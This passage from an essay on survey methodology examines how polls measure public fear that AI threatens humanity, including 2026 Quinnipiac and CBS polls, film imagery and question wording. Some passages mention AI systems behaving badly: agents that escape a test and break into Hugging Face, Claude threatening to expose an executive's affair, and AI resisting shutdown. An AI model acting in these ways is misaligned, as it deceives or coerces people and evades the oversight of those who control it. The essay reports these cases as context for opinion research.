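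*Validation of the Bahasa Malaysia Version* describes how researchers tested a Malay translation of the scale on a small group of academics to improve its readability, formatting and completion time. They did not assess whether the statements cover what the scale is supposed to measure (content validity), because they had kept the original statements. A test like this can catch clumsy sentences, but a reader who thinks of the delivery drivers would find this statement perfectly clear.

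## Harm by people or harm by autonomous AI: two polls of September 2026

In September 2026, two American pollsters asked the public about two kinds of harm, one that people do with AI and one that AI does on its own. These questions came close to asking respondents directly what they had in mind.

The Quinnipiac University Poll published its results on 30 September. It asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival: 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The words "could potentially" make concern easy to express, and "future" removes the objection, common in 2023, that present systems are too weak to hurt anyone. The poll also asked which of two things concerned people more.

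| Greater concern | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Humans using AI to do harm to humanity | 52% |
| Autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity | 33% |
| Neither will harm humanity (volunteered) | 2% |
| No opinion | 12% |

A Turkish news report, Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, puts the sample at 1,202 people. Quinnipiac normally polls by telephone. In its May poll, live interviewers called randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, and the reported margin of error was 3.4 points for 1,316 adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The same method would give a margin of about 3.6 points for 1,202 people. The margin on the 19-point lead for human misuse is wider, roughly 6 points, because anyone who switches between the two answers changes both shares. The true lead was therefore probably between 13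 and 25 points, which is too large to be explained by sampling error.

CBS News had published its own poll twelve days earlier. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worry that people will use the models to do harm. CBS News polls with YouGov, whose respondents answer online. A poll from that May (CBS News/YouGov, 2026) surveyed 2,064 adults, weighted by gender, age, race and education.

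People may feel sillier telling an interviewer by phone that they fear machines acting on their own than ticking a box online, so Quinnipiac's telephone poll could have understated support for the agents option. But misuse also ranked higher in the online poll, so embarrassment probably doesn't explain the result.

### What a forced choice hides

Quinnipiac asked people to choose between the two harms, while CBS asked about each separately. The three invented towns below show what each method can miss. Each town has 100 adults, 15 of whom fear neither harm and decline to choose.

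In Town A, the other 85 fear both harms, and 52 of them fear misuse more. In Town B, 52 people fear only misuse and 33 fear only autonomous agents. In Town C, 85 people fear both, as in Town A, but 52 of them fear agents more.

| Town | Fear misuse | Fear agents | Choose misuse | Choose agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 85 | 52 | 33 |
| B | 52 | 33 | 52 | 33 |
| C | 85 | 85 | 33 | 52 |

A pollster who asked only the forced-choice question would get the same result in Towns A and B, even though 85 people in one and 33 in the other are afraid of agents. Asking only the separate questions would give the same results in Towns A and C.

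The CBS result suggests that the United States isn't like Town B. If more than half of a population worries about one thing and more than half about another, some people must worry about both. To use invented figures, if 60% worried about AI acting on its own and 70% about misuse, between 30% (60 + 70 − 100) and 60% would worry about both. If CBS asked the same people both questions, it can find the exact overlap by comparing each person's answers.

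The two polls can also be combined, though cautiously, because their wording differed. More than half of Americans told CBS that they worried about AI acting on its own, but only 33% chose autonomous agents in Quinnipiac's poll. If both polls describe the same public, at least 17% of adults worry about AI acting on its own but didn't choose autonomous agents. A headline saying that "only a third of Americans fear rogue AI" would leave them out.

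Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from the results that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. More Americans did put misuse first, but the 19-point lead doesn't measure how much more worried anybody is. Someone who finds misuse slightly more worrying counts as much as someone who fears criminals and dismisses the idea of rogue agents.

When asked "which concerns you more?", 12% had no opinion, compared with only 2% on the survival question. Some of the 12% may have been equally afraid of both harms, and if interviewers had no code for "both", they may have had to record that answer as no opinion. Others may not have known what an autonomous AI agent was.

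Separate questions have the same weakness as YouGov's ratings, since a respondent can express concern about everything without having to choose between concerns. But not everyone does. In the poll Ortutay and Sanders described, only about half said promoting technological innovation was highly important, while eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

### What each option covers

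Quinnipiac's question separates some of the four invented respondents. The nurse, who fears extremists with a virus, chooses misuse. The postman and the programmer both choose autonomous agents, so the 33% who gave that answer may include people thinking of film robots and people thinking of misaligned systems, in any proportion.

The bookkeeper's worry fits neither option well. She doesn't imagine anyone trying to hurt people, but employers do use AI to replace workers, and she may well count this as humans using AI to do harm. The driver in Minnesota could reasonably give either answer, because the self-driving trucks that worried him are autonomous, but a haulage company would be using them.

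Both options are also about "harm to humanity", which is much weaker than a threat to human survival. A flood of faked videos could harm humanity without killing anyone. So the 52% can't be read as the share who expect people to use AI to cause extinction, or the 33% as the share who expect AI to cause it alone.

The phrase "autonomous AI agents" is also harder to understand than "humans". In the AI industry, an agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, but Gallup's interviews suggest that many people think of AI as a chatbot that answers questions. Respondents who didn't recognise the term may have chosen the option they understood. CBS described AI models acting "on their own", which people can understand without technical vocabulary.

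Sometimes both options describe the same event. If a criminal tells an agent to steal from a bank and leaves it to work out how, the criminal is using AI to do harm and the agent is acting autonomously. If a company releases an agent that it hasn't tested properly and the agent does damage that nobody asked for, some respondents would blame the agent and others the company. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not much. Someone who distrusts them may take "humans using AI to do harm" to mean the companies.

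### Pictures from the news

Autonomous agents were in the news in the summer before both polls, especially the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. By September, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Quinnipiac's press release opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Ortutay and Sanders wrote that the risk of AI evading human control was "once the stuff of science fiction" but had become a more pressing concern.

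That doesn't necessarily mean that people now picture the news when they answer. But many have little experience of their own to draw on. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 47% of adults thought AI affected their day-to-day lives only a little or not at all. Their ideas about AI must come largely from other people, fiction or the news, which had started to cover something new.

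The break-in gives a respondent a fairly specific picture of software, built by a well-known company, that escapes from a test and gets into somebody else's computers. The software has no robot body and doesn't need to hate people, so this picture is much closer to what the programmer has in mind than to the *Terminator*. But nobody died at Hugging Face, so a respondent who starts from the news has to imagine how a more capable agent might go on to end humanity, and may have only a film to draw on for that part.

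The break-in could also have made people more afraid of misuse, because agents that can break into a technology company's systems would be useful to thieves and hostile governments. A respondent could fear this without worrying that the agents had escaped control. So a large rise in concern after July wouldn't by itself show that more people feared AI with aims of its own.

There is only indirect evidence of a change. The Existential Risk Observatory found more people naming AI as a possible cause of extinction that summer, but a one-word answer doesn't show whether the respondent was thinking of Hugging Face. Quinnipiac found little change in opinion about everyday life, with 55% of adults in March and 53% in September expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That isn't surprising, because few people's daily lives depend on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

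Many Americans already saw AI as a threat to humanity in 2023, before the agents of 2026 existed. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports a Quinnipiac poll from that year in which 54% thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help. The question made people choose between threat and help, so the difference between its 54% and the 73% of September 2026 isn't evidence of a trend.

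### How to tell events from films

The obvious method is a random probe asking respondents how they had imagined the threat to human survival. Mentions of a company's name, a hacked computer or an agent escaping from a test would suggest that they were thinking of the news, while armed robots or a film title would suggest fiction. Many answers, such as "it gets out of control", would fit both, and coders should leave those unassigned.

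This would show what people pictured at the time of the survey. To show that the news had changed what they pictured, a pollster would also need answers from before July 2026. The written answers Pew collected in June 2025 could serve as a rough baseline if Pew asked the same question again and coders went back to the full text, because the category "AI taking over" is too broad to show a change.

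Another possible baseline is what people know about AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the results. Fewer than half of the respondents could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive, and fewer still its ability to resist being shut down. If many more people gave accurate answers now, they would presumably have learned something from the coverage. But a person can know that an AI system resisted shutdown and still think of a red-eyed robot when a pollster mentions extinction.

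A split sample could test whether news of the break-in affects people's answers. One half would read a short, neutral account of the break-in before everyone answered Quinnipiac's question. With 600 people in each half, a difference of more than about six points in the share choosing agents would be hard to attribute to chance. The result would probably understate the effect of the news, because many people in the other half would already know about the break-in. Comparing people who have heard of the break-in with people who haven't would be cheap but not very convincing, because those who follow technology news probably had different ideas about AI before July.

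If another incident happened to occur during a poll, pollsters could also compare people who answered just before the news broke with those who answered just after.

### Misuse as a reading of the extinction question

Some specialists share the fear of misuse, so the 52% did not necessarily miss the point by thinking of something other than a machine escaping control. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked the public about a federal programme in which government experts test the most advanced models before release. AIPI (2026) said the tests would focus on national security risks, such as whether a model could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks, all of which are forms of misuse. Malicious use was also the largest category in the University College London survey of AI researchers.

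The nurse's virus shows how such a catastrophe could come about. Very few people want to kill on a huge scale, and very few have the training to make a dangerous virus. Everyone else has been protected because hardly anyone belongs to both groups. A model that could give expert help to anybody might let someone with the motive make a virus without the training. The model in this example has no aims of its own and always obeys, so making AI more obedient wouldn't solve the problem and could make it worse.

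If the attackers in this story could not have managed as well without AI, then AI is part of the cause, even though the virus does the killing. A respondent who mentions AI for that reason hasn't misunderstood the question. If the attackers could have managed just as well without it, the nurse is really afraid of bioweapons.

A harder objection to answer is that misuse might kill enormous numbers of people but probably not everybody. Most attackers want something that requires survivors, such as territory or a new government, and even a terrible epidemic might miss remote places. A fear of misuse therefore fits Quinnipiac's "threaten human survival" better than YouGov's "end of the human race". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety likewise distinguished malicious use from the threat to human existence. Still, ordinary motives would not restrain a small group that wanted everyone dead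 or a war that escalated out of control, and a respondent only has to think that such a thing could happen.

A larger difficulty is that many of the 52% may not have been thinking of weapons. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that misuse by "bad actors" was among the main reasons Americans gave, in their own words, for calling AI unsafe, along with inaccurate information and too little control and regulation. Civiqs polled more than 10,000 people between April and August 2025, so this fear was common well before the break-in. But "bad actors" can mean scammers who fake a grandson's voice to get money as well as terrorists, and Pew's misuse category also covers scams and hacking.

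Asking "What is the worst thing you think people might do with AI?" would separate most of these respondents. It would be fair to count those who described a man-made plague as people who fear that AI threatens human survival, but not those who described the fake grandson, however worried they were.

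## Film robots and conscious machines

In a September Quinnipiac poll, a third of Americans said they worried more about autonomous AI agents than about human misuse of AI. Sceptics say people have such fears because they have watched *The Terminator*. A few of the Americans who rejected the extinction warning in 2023 gave the same explanation. If they are right, polls about extinction mostly measure the influence of the *Terminator* films.

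### The case for blaming films

Most people have seen a film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The films also resemble each other. *Position* (2024), a paper on unscientific claims about AI, describes a study of highly rated science-fiction films in which 74 of 108 robots were human-shaped. In the usual plot, people treat the machines as inferior, but the machines are self-aware and want to survive, and humanity ends up in danger.

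*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most participants, asked for their impressions of the term "AI", talked about watching science fiction. They mentioned Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, and HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that even AI experts turn to fictional precedents because real ones are so scarce, and finds it surprising that people don't mention the *Terminator* more often.

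The fear also predates the technology that now prompts it. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 36% of Britons thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. That was more than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't have been thinking of chatbots or runaway agents. Films are the obvious alternative, but some respondents may simply have believed the famous physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in December 2014 that AI could end the human race.

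### What Britons said about AI before ChatGPT

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal reported an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. They asked the 85% who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered.

| What the description included | Share of the 622 answers |
|---|---|
| Computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding | 42% |
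| Robots | 25% |
| A hope or fear | 12% |
| Fiction | 2% |

The paper's abstract describes the second row as the 25% who "thought it meant robots", but the 156 people in that row had only mentioned robots. Someone who wrote "computers and robots that can learn" would have a reasonable idea of AI. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, of whom two named *The Terminator* and two named *Star Trek*.

Cave and colleagues then gave respondents a definition of AI and eight short statements about its future, based on hopes and fears common in stories and other writing. Respondents said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

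| Idea | Had come across it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| AI provides smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| People come to prefer AI's company to each other's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

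The idea of computers becoming more powerful than people is the closest to a film plot. Cave and colleagues call it "Uprising", but respondents saw a statement about power that didn't mention robots, hostility or deaths. So the 45% figure can't be read as concern about extinction.

In the row about preferring AI's company, only a fifth of respondents remembered coming across the idea, yet half were concerned about it. People can evidently hear of a possibility for the first time in a survey and dislike it at once. But some respondents may have forgotten coming across it before, so this is only modest evidence against the view that films create the fear.

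Robots are probably less central to people's idea of AI now. In Gallup's interviews in late 2025, which included Britons, participants mostly talked about chatbots. The UK government's survey series *Public attitudes to data and AI* found after ChatGPT's release that "scary" was still a common word for AI and that a growing share of people expected it to harm society overall. This suggests that metal bodies were not the main source of fear, which should otherwise have eased as AI became something people typed to. However, the growing pessimism could be about jobs or privacy.

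### First thoughts and film viewing

In March 2020, NORC, a research organisation based at the University of Chicago, asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) sorted the answers into categories in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*.

| First thing that came to mind | People | Share |
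|---|---|---|
| Robots | 554 | 29% |
| Any danger from AI | 260 | 13% |
| The end of the world, or AI taking over | 56 | 3% |
| Any science fiction | 203 | 10% |
| *The Terminator* or Skynet | 35 | 2% |

Respondents mentioned robots about as often as in Britain, but science fiction far more often. The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. People describing AI to a friend try to be informative and may leave out a film they thought of, while people asked for their first thoughts have more reason to name it. "Scary Robots" therefore probably understates how easily films come to mind.

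Science fiction can come to mind without causing fear. Brewer and colleagues found that people who often watched science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to mention a danger. The odds of mentioning a danger rose by about a third with each step up a four-step scale of how often people followed technology news. People who followed it more were also more likely to mention benefits. Those who named science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else, while those who named a danger supported it less.

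NORC interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. Watching science fiction didn't by itself predict whether their support for AI had risen or fallen. It was associated with a less favourable change among people who often talked about technology, and a more favourable one among people who followed technology news. Films may therefore matter more once people discuss them, but they don't seem to make everyone more afraid.

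The measure of viewing records only how often people watch science fiction now, so someone who saw *The Terminator* once in 1984 and never forgot it would count as a non-viewer.

### Showing people Skynet

The same NORC survey contained the most direct test of film imagery. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned respondents to see one of three sets of pictures or none. One set showed Skynet's logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Another showed friendly-looking personal robots, and the third showed Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants. Respondents also read that AI could improve lives, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both statements or neither. They then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to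 4 (strong support).

The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants and read about the benefits. These combinations explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Still, newspapers often print a warning about AI next to a picture of a Terminator, the combination that lowered support most.

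This is a weak test of the sceptics' claim. Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI, and a person can want to fund research on something they consider dangerous. Also, most people in the group without pictures had presumably seen the films already, so the experiment tested only the effect of a reminder. That effect could well be very small even if decades of exposure to the films had strongly influenced people's views.

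The political scientist Charli Carpenter reports a similar result for the phrase "killer robots". People supported a campaign against such weapons equally whether its name included "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter concluded that people are frightened by the weapons themselves rather than the label.

No researchers seem to have published an experiment in which they showed people film images before a survey question about extinction, or asked people who fear extinction where their picture of it came from. In 2019, Cave and colleagues recommended research on where such ideas come from.

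### Fear of a machine with a mind

Machines in films often turn dangerous when they become conscious, so respondents who fear AI might be picturing a conscious machine, with or without a robot's body. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, studies attitudes to sentient AI in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a supplement to the survey, in which 1,099 US adults answered YouGov's extinction question between May and July 2023. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that 51.5% were concerned, compared with 46% in YouGov's April poll.

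Respondents in the AIMS supplement had read a definition of "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities built by humans, "with or without a physical body", that exist now or may exist in the future. The definition's examples were robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs. YouGov's question mentions none of these.

With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points, so the 5.5-point difference is probably real. But the definition may not be the cause, because the Sentience Institute also recruited from different panels, asked many more questions about AI, and was collecting answers when the Center for AI Safety published its warning on 30 May. At most, the comparison suggests that mentioning robots and brain copies doesn't change the result much. That could be because robots make little difference to people's concern,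 or because most of YouGov's respondents had thought of robots unprompted.

The AIMS researchers did not ask whether sentient AI would end humanity. They asked some questions about "sentient" AIs in the main survey and about AIs in general in the supplement, but the answers they compared measure moral concern for the machines, such as whether torturing them is wrong. Their questions about bans come closer to measuring fear. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports 69.5% support for banning sentient AI and 62.9% for banning AI smarter than humans.

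The survey defined sentience as the capacity for "positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". Some respondents may have wanted to prevent machines from suffering, and others may have felt that nobody should create a mind at all. The higher figure for sentient AI therefore doesn't show that consciousness frightens people more than intelligence does. A ban on sentience would do little to protect the programmer, who fears a capable system whether or not it feels anything.

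Pauketat and colleagues found that people who attributed more mental capacities to language models such as ChatGPT felt less threatened by AI, the opposite of what we would expect if people feared conscious machines. But their measure of "mind" included being friendly, upholding human values and having goals that are safe for humans. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is kind and harmless scores highly on it, so it is unsurprising that high scorers feel less threatened. Seeking power, having motivations of one's own and choosing one's own goals formed a separate group in the data. These qualities are much closer to the programmer's worry, but the researchers left their connection with fear of extinction for later work.

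Respondents who agreed that "reality matches science fiction" saw slightly more risk in AI. They also trusted it more and felt more positive about it, and both of these associations were stronger than the one with risk.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments in which participants given either of the two most effective definitions of AI learned that it detects patterns in data, and focused less on AI as sentient or conscious. Giving one of these definitions to only half of a survey's respondents may be a better test of whether concern about extinction depends on imagining a conscious machine.

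### Does it matter if a model "thinks"?

Besides films, people may get the idea that AI has a mind from journalists and companies, who routinely write that a model "thinks" or "decides". Critics worry that readers take this literally. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such wording on 815 Americans from Prolific who had no background in computer science.

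Participants read seven or eight pages of edited articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on Netflix or Amazon. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, participants read either that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them".

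A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of warnings instead. It included an account of a test in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

Before and after reading, all participants answered questions about AI, including several about losing control of it. One was that when AI systems are advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". Participants also wrote a few sentences describing a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot. A language model then counted the phrases that described the chatbot as if it were human.

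Hou and colleagues measured the effect of the wording by subtracting the average change among readers of the plain version from the average change among readers of the human-like one. If agreement with the loss-of-control items rose by 0.3 points in the human-like group and 0.2 in the plain group, the effect would be 0.1. They assessed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent, though it can also be inconclusive.

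| Comparison | Loss of control | Human-like language in participants' own writing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like or plain wording, language models | Inconclusive | Strong evidence of no effect |
| Human-like or plain wording, recommendation systems | Evidence of no effect | Inconclusive |
| Human-like or plain wording, both technologies | Evidence of no effect | Weak evidence of no effect |
| Before and after the Doomsday packet | Inconclusive | Increase |

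For both technologies together, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect, and the other was inconclusive. A few human-sounding verbs evidently have little effect on their own, though results from a single reading session can't rule out an effect from years of headlines.

The warnings had more effect. Readers of the Doomsday packet came to see AI's effect on society as worse and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers on loss of control were inconclusive, perhaps because the group was small and the questions differed before and after.

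People who read the doomsday warnings also described the chatbot in more human terms afterwards. This result had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from doing the task twice. If the warnings did cause it, pollsters should be careful with an answer like "it's plotting against us", because a respondent who seems to be describing a film may have read about Claude's threat.

### What people take from a film

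Films therefore probably give many people a picture of dangerous AI, but there is little sign that they cause most of the fear. Arguments can raise people's estimates of the risk without any film. Kestin and Soares found that among 89 people who attended Soares's event at Harvard, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The audience was self-selected, so it is a poor guide to the public.

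A respondent who writes "robots" may be thinking of a film, a video of a real robot, or a picture of the Terminator beside a tabloid story about AI. Some people call any clever machine a robot. YouGov's list put robots and AI in a single option, and the Existential Risk Observatory counts both as the same answer, so their results don't distinguish between these respondents. Even someone who names *The Terminator* may be using it as shorthand for a worry that came from elsewhere, as a programmer might to avoid a long explanation.

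It also matters which part of the film people believe. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) points out that Skynet is malevolent, while serious arguments about AI risk focus more on systems that are indifferent to people. A viewer who learns from the film to watch for hostile robots might feel safe with a polite program in a data centre. But Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off, and a viewer who remembers that has understood something important about the programmer's worry.

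HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better guide to AI risk than Skynet. It has no humanoid body and speaks calmly, and it kills most of a spaceship's crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. A coder who classified every mention of HAL as "science fiction" would group some fairly well-informed respondents with people who fear a robot like Ultron. Asking "What is it about the film that worries you?" would separate them.

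## How mixed interpretations change what a percentage shows

Film robots, lost jobs, misuse and misaligned agents can all feed into the same headline number. To see how, sort the respondents by what they had in mind when they answered, with a separate group for people who had nothing particular in mind. Each group adds its share of all adults, multiplied by the share of its members who say they are concerned:

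headline number = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here p is the share of adults with a given picture, and c is the share of those adults who say they are concerned. Someone with two pictures at once can go into a group for that combination.

The invented figures below are for a poll taken before and after a widely reported attack in which criminals use AI to shut down hospitals.

| Picture | Before: have it | Before: of these, concerned | Before: points added | After: have it | After: of these, concerned | After: points added |
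|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film robots | 20% | 30% | 6 | 20% | 30% | 6 |
| Lost jobs and purpose | 20% | 50% | 10 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Misuse | 25% | 60% | 15 | 35% | 80% | 28 |
| Misaligned agent | 15% | 60% | 9 | 15% | 60% | 9 |
| Nothing in particular | 20% | 30% | 6 | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Total | 100% | | 46 | 100% | | 56 |

The headline number rises from 46% to 56%, but the share who picture a misaligned agent and are concerned is 9% both times. The rise comes entirely from misuse, which more people now picture and which worries them more. A newspaper might well misreport the rise as more people fearing that AI will turn on humanity.

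The headline number can also stay the same while the fears behind it change. Suppose that a year later a tenth of all adults have switched from picturing criminals to picturing a misaligned agent, and that 80% of them are concerned, as before. Misaligned agents now account for 17 points of the headline number, nearly double the earlier 9, and misuse accounts for 20 instead of 28, so the total stays at 56%.

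Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 43% of the youngest adults and 44% of the oldest were concerned, but the two groups could be picturing different things. Out of every 100 of the youngest adults, the 43 who are concerned could include 20 who picture a misaligned agent, 14 a world without work and 9 misuse. Among the oldest, the 44 could include 27 who picture misuse, 12 robots and only 5 a misaligned agent. The gap YouGov found between liberals and conservatives could also come from picturing different things, or from different levels of worry about the same thing.

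An ordinary poll gives only the total. With five pictures, that total depends on nine unknown quantities: five rates of concern and four shares (the fifth share is whatever remains). Asking only the worried people for their reasons, as Pew did, shows how much each picture adds to the total, but not how common the picture is or how likely the people who hold it are to be concerned. In the second poll above, misuse adds 28 points because 35% of adults picture it and 80% of them are concerned. It would add just as much if 56% pictured it and half of them were concerned. To tell these cases apart, a pollster also has to ask the people who aren't worried what they had in mind.

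### Limits on the overlap in Quinnipiac's poll

The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 allows a rough version of this calculation. It found that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. When they had to choose, 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents and 52% about humans using AI to do harm. The release reports the two sets of answers separately, so we can't tell exactly how many of the 73% were more concerned about agents, but the percentages put limits on that number.

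Only 33% of adults chose agents, so at most 33% can have both chosen agents and been concerned about survival.

The lower limit is 6%, because 27% of respondents didn't say they were concerned about survival (25% were unconcerned, and the rest presumably gave no answer). Even if all of them chose agents, they would account for only 27 of the 33 points, and the other 6 would have to come from people who were concerned. In general, the overlap between two answers with percentage shares a and b is at least a + b − 100, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller share.

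| Greater concern | Smallest overlap with the 73% | Largest overlap | Share of the 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents (33%) | 73 + 33 − 100 = 6% of adults | 33% of adults | 8% to 45% |
| Humans using AI to do harm (52%) | 73 + 52 − 100 = 25% of adults | 52% of adults | 34% to 71% |

Although these limits are wide, they show that people who put agents first make up less than half of the 73%. At least 40 of the 73 points come from people who chose misuse or neither, though many of them may also fear agents.

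The same arithmetic is nearly useless for the 38% of adults who were very concerned. Those among them who chose agents could make up anywhere from 0% to 33% of all adults, and those who chose misuse could make up anywhere from 0% to 38%.

Some of the extremes are also implausible. The 2% who volunteered that neither would harm humanity were almost certainly unconcerned about survival, which raises the two lower limits to 8% and 27%. The other unconcerned people are unlikely to have all picked the same option. If concerned and unconcerned people chose in the same proportions, the overlaps would be about 24% for agents and 38% for misuse. That is only a guess, since people who dismiss the threat to survival may be especially likely to dismiss autonomous agents.

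Quinnipiac could replace the guess with a cross-tabulation, a table of the answers to one question split by the answers to another. It would split the choice between agents and misuse by the answers on human survival, with "very" and "somewhat" concerned kept apart. This would take almost no extra work, provided the same people answered both questions. If the table showed that 80% of those who chose agents were concerned about survival, the overlap would be 0.80 × 33%, or about 26% of adults. That wouldn't prove that those 26% were thinking of agents when they answered the survival question, but it would be much better than a range from 6% to 33%.

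### What happens when people get a definition

People interpret even plain factual questions differently. The American government regularly asks a sample of the public, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" The answer determines who counts as a smoker in the rest of the survey. Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad tested whether everyone understood such questions in the same way.

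Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* describes the test, in which 125 New Yorkers first answered the government's tobacco questions about their own lives by telephone in a laboratory. They then filled in a multiple-choice questionnaire about what they had taken the words to mean. Finally, they answered the original questions again, this time with standard definitions beside them.

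Over 59% of the time, the respondent's understanding differed from the survey designers' on at least one point. Some people counted cigars, pipes or marijuana as cigarettes, and some left out cigarettes they hadn't bought themselves or had only taken a puff of. Most of these differences didn't affect the answer, since someone who has never smoked anything would give the same answer under any definition of a cigarette. But respondents changed their answers in 45% of the cases where their understanding had differed, or roughly a quarter of all answers. On the question about 100 cigarettes, different readings put 10% of respondents in the wrong group. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, a later report covering 131 interviews, found that 12% changed their answer to that question.

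The percentage of smokers could have been wrong by less than 12 points. If 6% of people changed from "yes" to "no" and 6% from "no" to "yes", the total would stay the same, but the survey would have asked 12% of people the wrong follow-up questions. Some respondents may also have changed their answers just because they were answering a second time.

A telephone experiment by Conrad and Schober gives an idea of how often that happens. They asked 227 people across the United States ten questions about housing and purchases, such as whether they had had any moving expenses in the past year, and asked them again a week later. In half of the second interviews, the interviewer could explain what the words were supposed to cover. People changed 22% of their answers in those interviews and 11% in the others. So about half of the changes in the interviews that allowed explanations were probably ordinary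 inconsistency, and the explanations caused the rest. The purchases people listed after an explanation were also much more likely to fit the official definitions, so people weren't changing their answers at random.

Pollsters could also define their terms in questions about extinction, but doing so might change respondents' attitudes. Conrad and Schober warn that people's interpretations of words vary at least as much in attitude questions as in factual ones, so polls of attitudes may partly measure interpretations. But they don't know whether anyone can clarify an attitude question without influencing the attitude. Telling respondents that cigars don't count as cigarettes doesn't change what they have smoked, but explaining how a misaligned agent might come to kill everybody could easily make them more afraid of one, or convince them that the whole idea is ridiculous.

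The government also has an official definition of smoking to check the answers against. Pollsters who ask about AI ending humanity usually haven't decided whether the nurse's virus counts. Until they do, we can say that she and the programmer understood the question differently, but not that she misunderstood it.

Pollsters also can't rely on respondents to notice when they have misunderstood a question. Conrad and Schober (2000) point out that people in ordinary conversation can keep talking until they believe they understand a subject the same way. A respondent has little reason to do that, because the words in a poll look familiar and misreading them has no bad consequences for the respondent. In one laboratory study, people could click for a definition while they answered questions on a screen. When the researchers merely mentioned that definitions were available, people clicked in only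 23% of the cases where the definition mattered.

### Specialists who answer different questions

Surveys of experts have the same problem. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each researcher answered one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

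| What the researchers put a probability on | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% |

The first median is lower than the second, but it should be at least as high. If humanity dies out because people can't control AI systems, then AI advances have caused its extinction. The first version therefore covers everything in the second, along with other routes such as misuse. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the two groups should have had similar opinions.

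The difference is probably not due to chance, since the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. But it is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group answers differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the main paper on the survey, reports that between 41% and 51% of researchers gave answers of 10% or more, depending on the version of the question.

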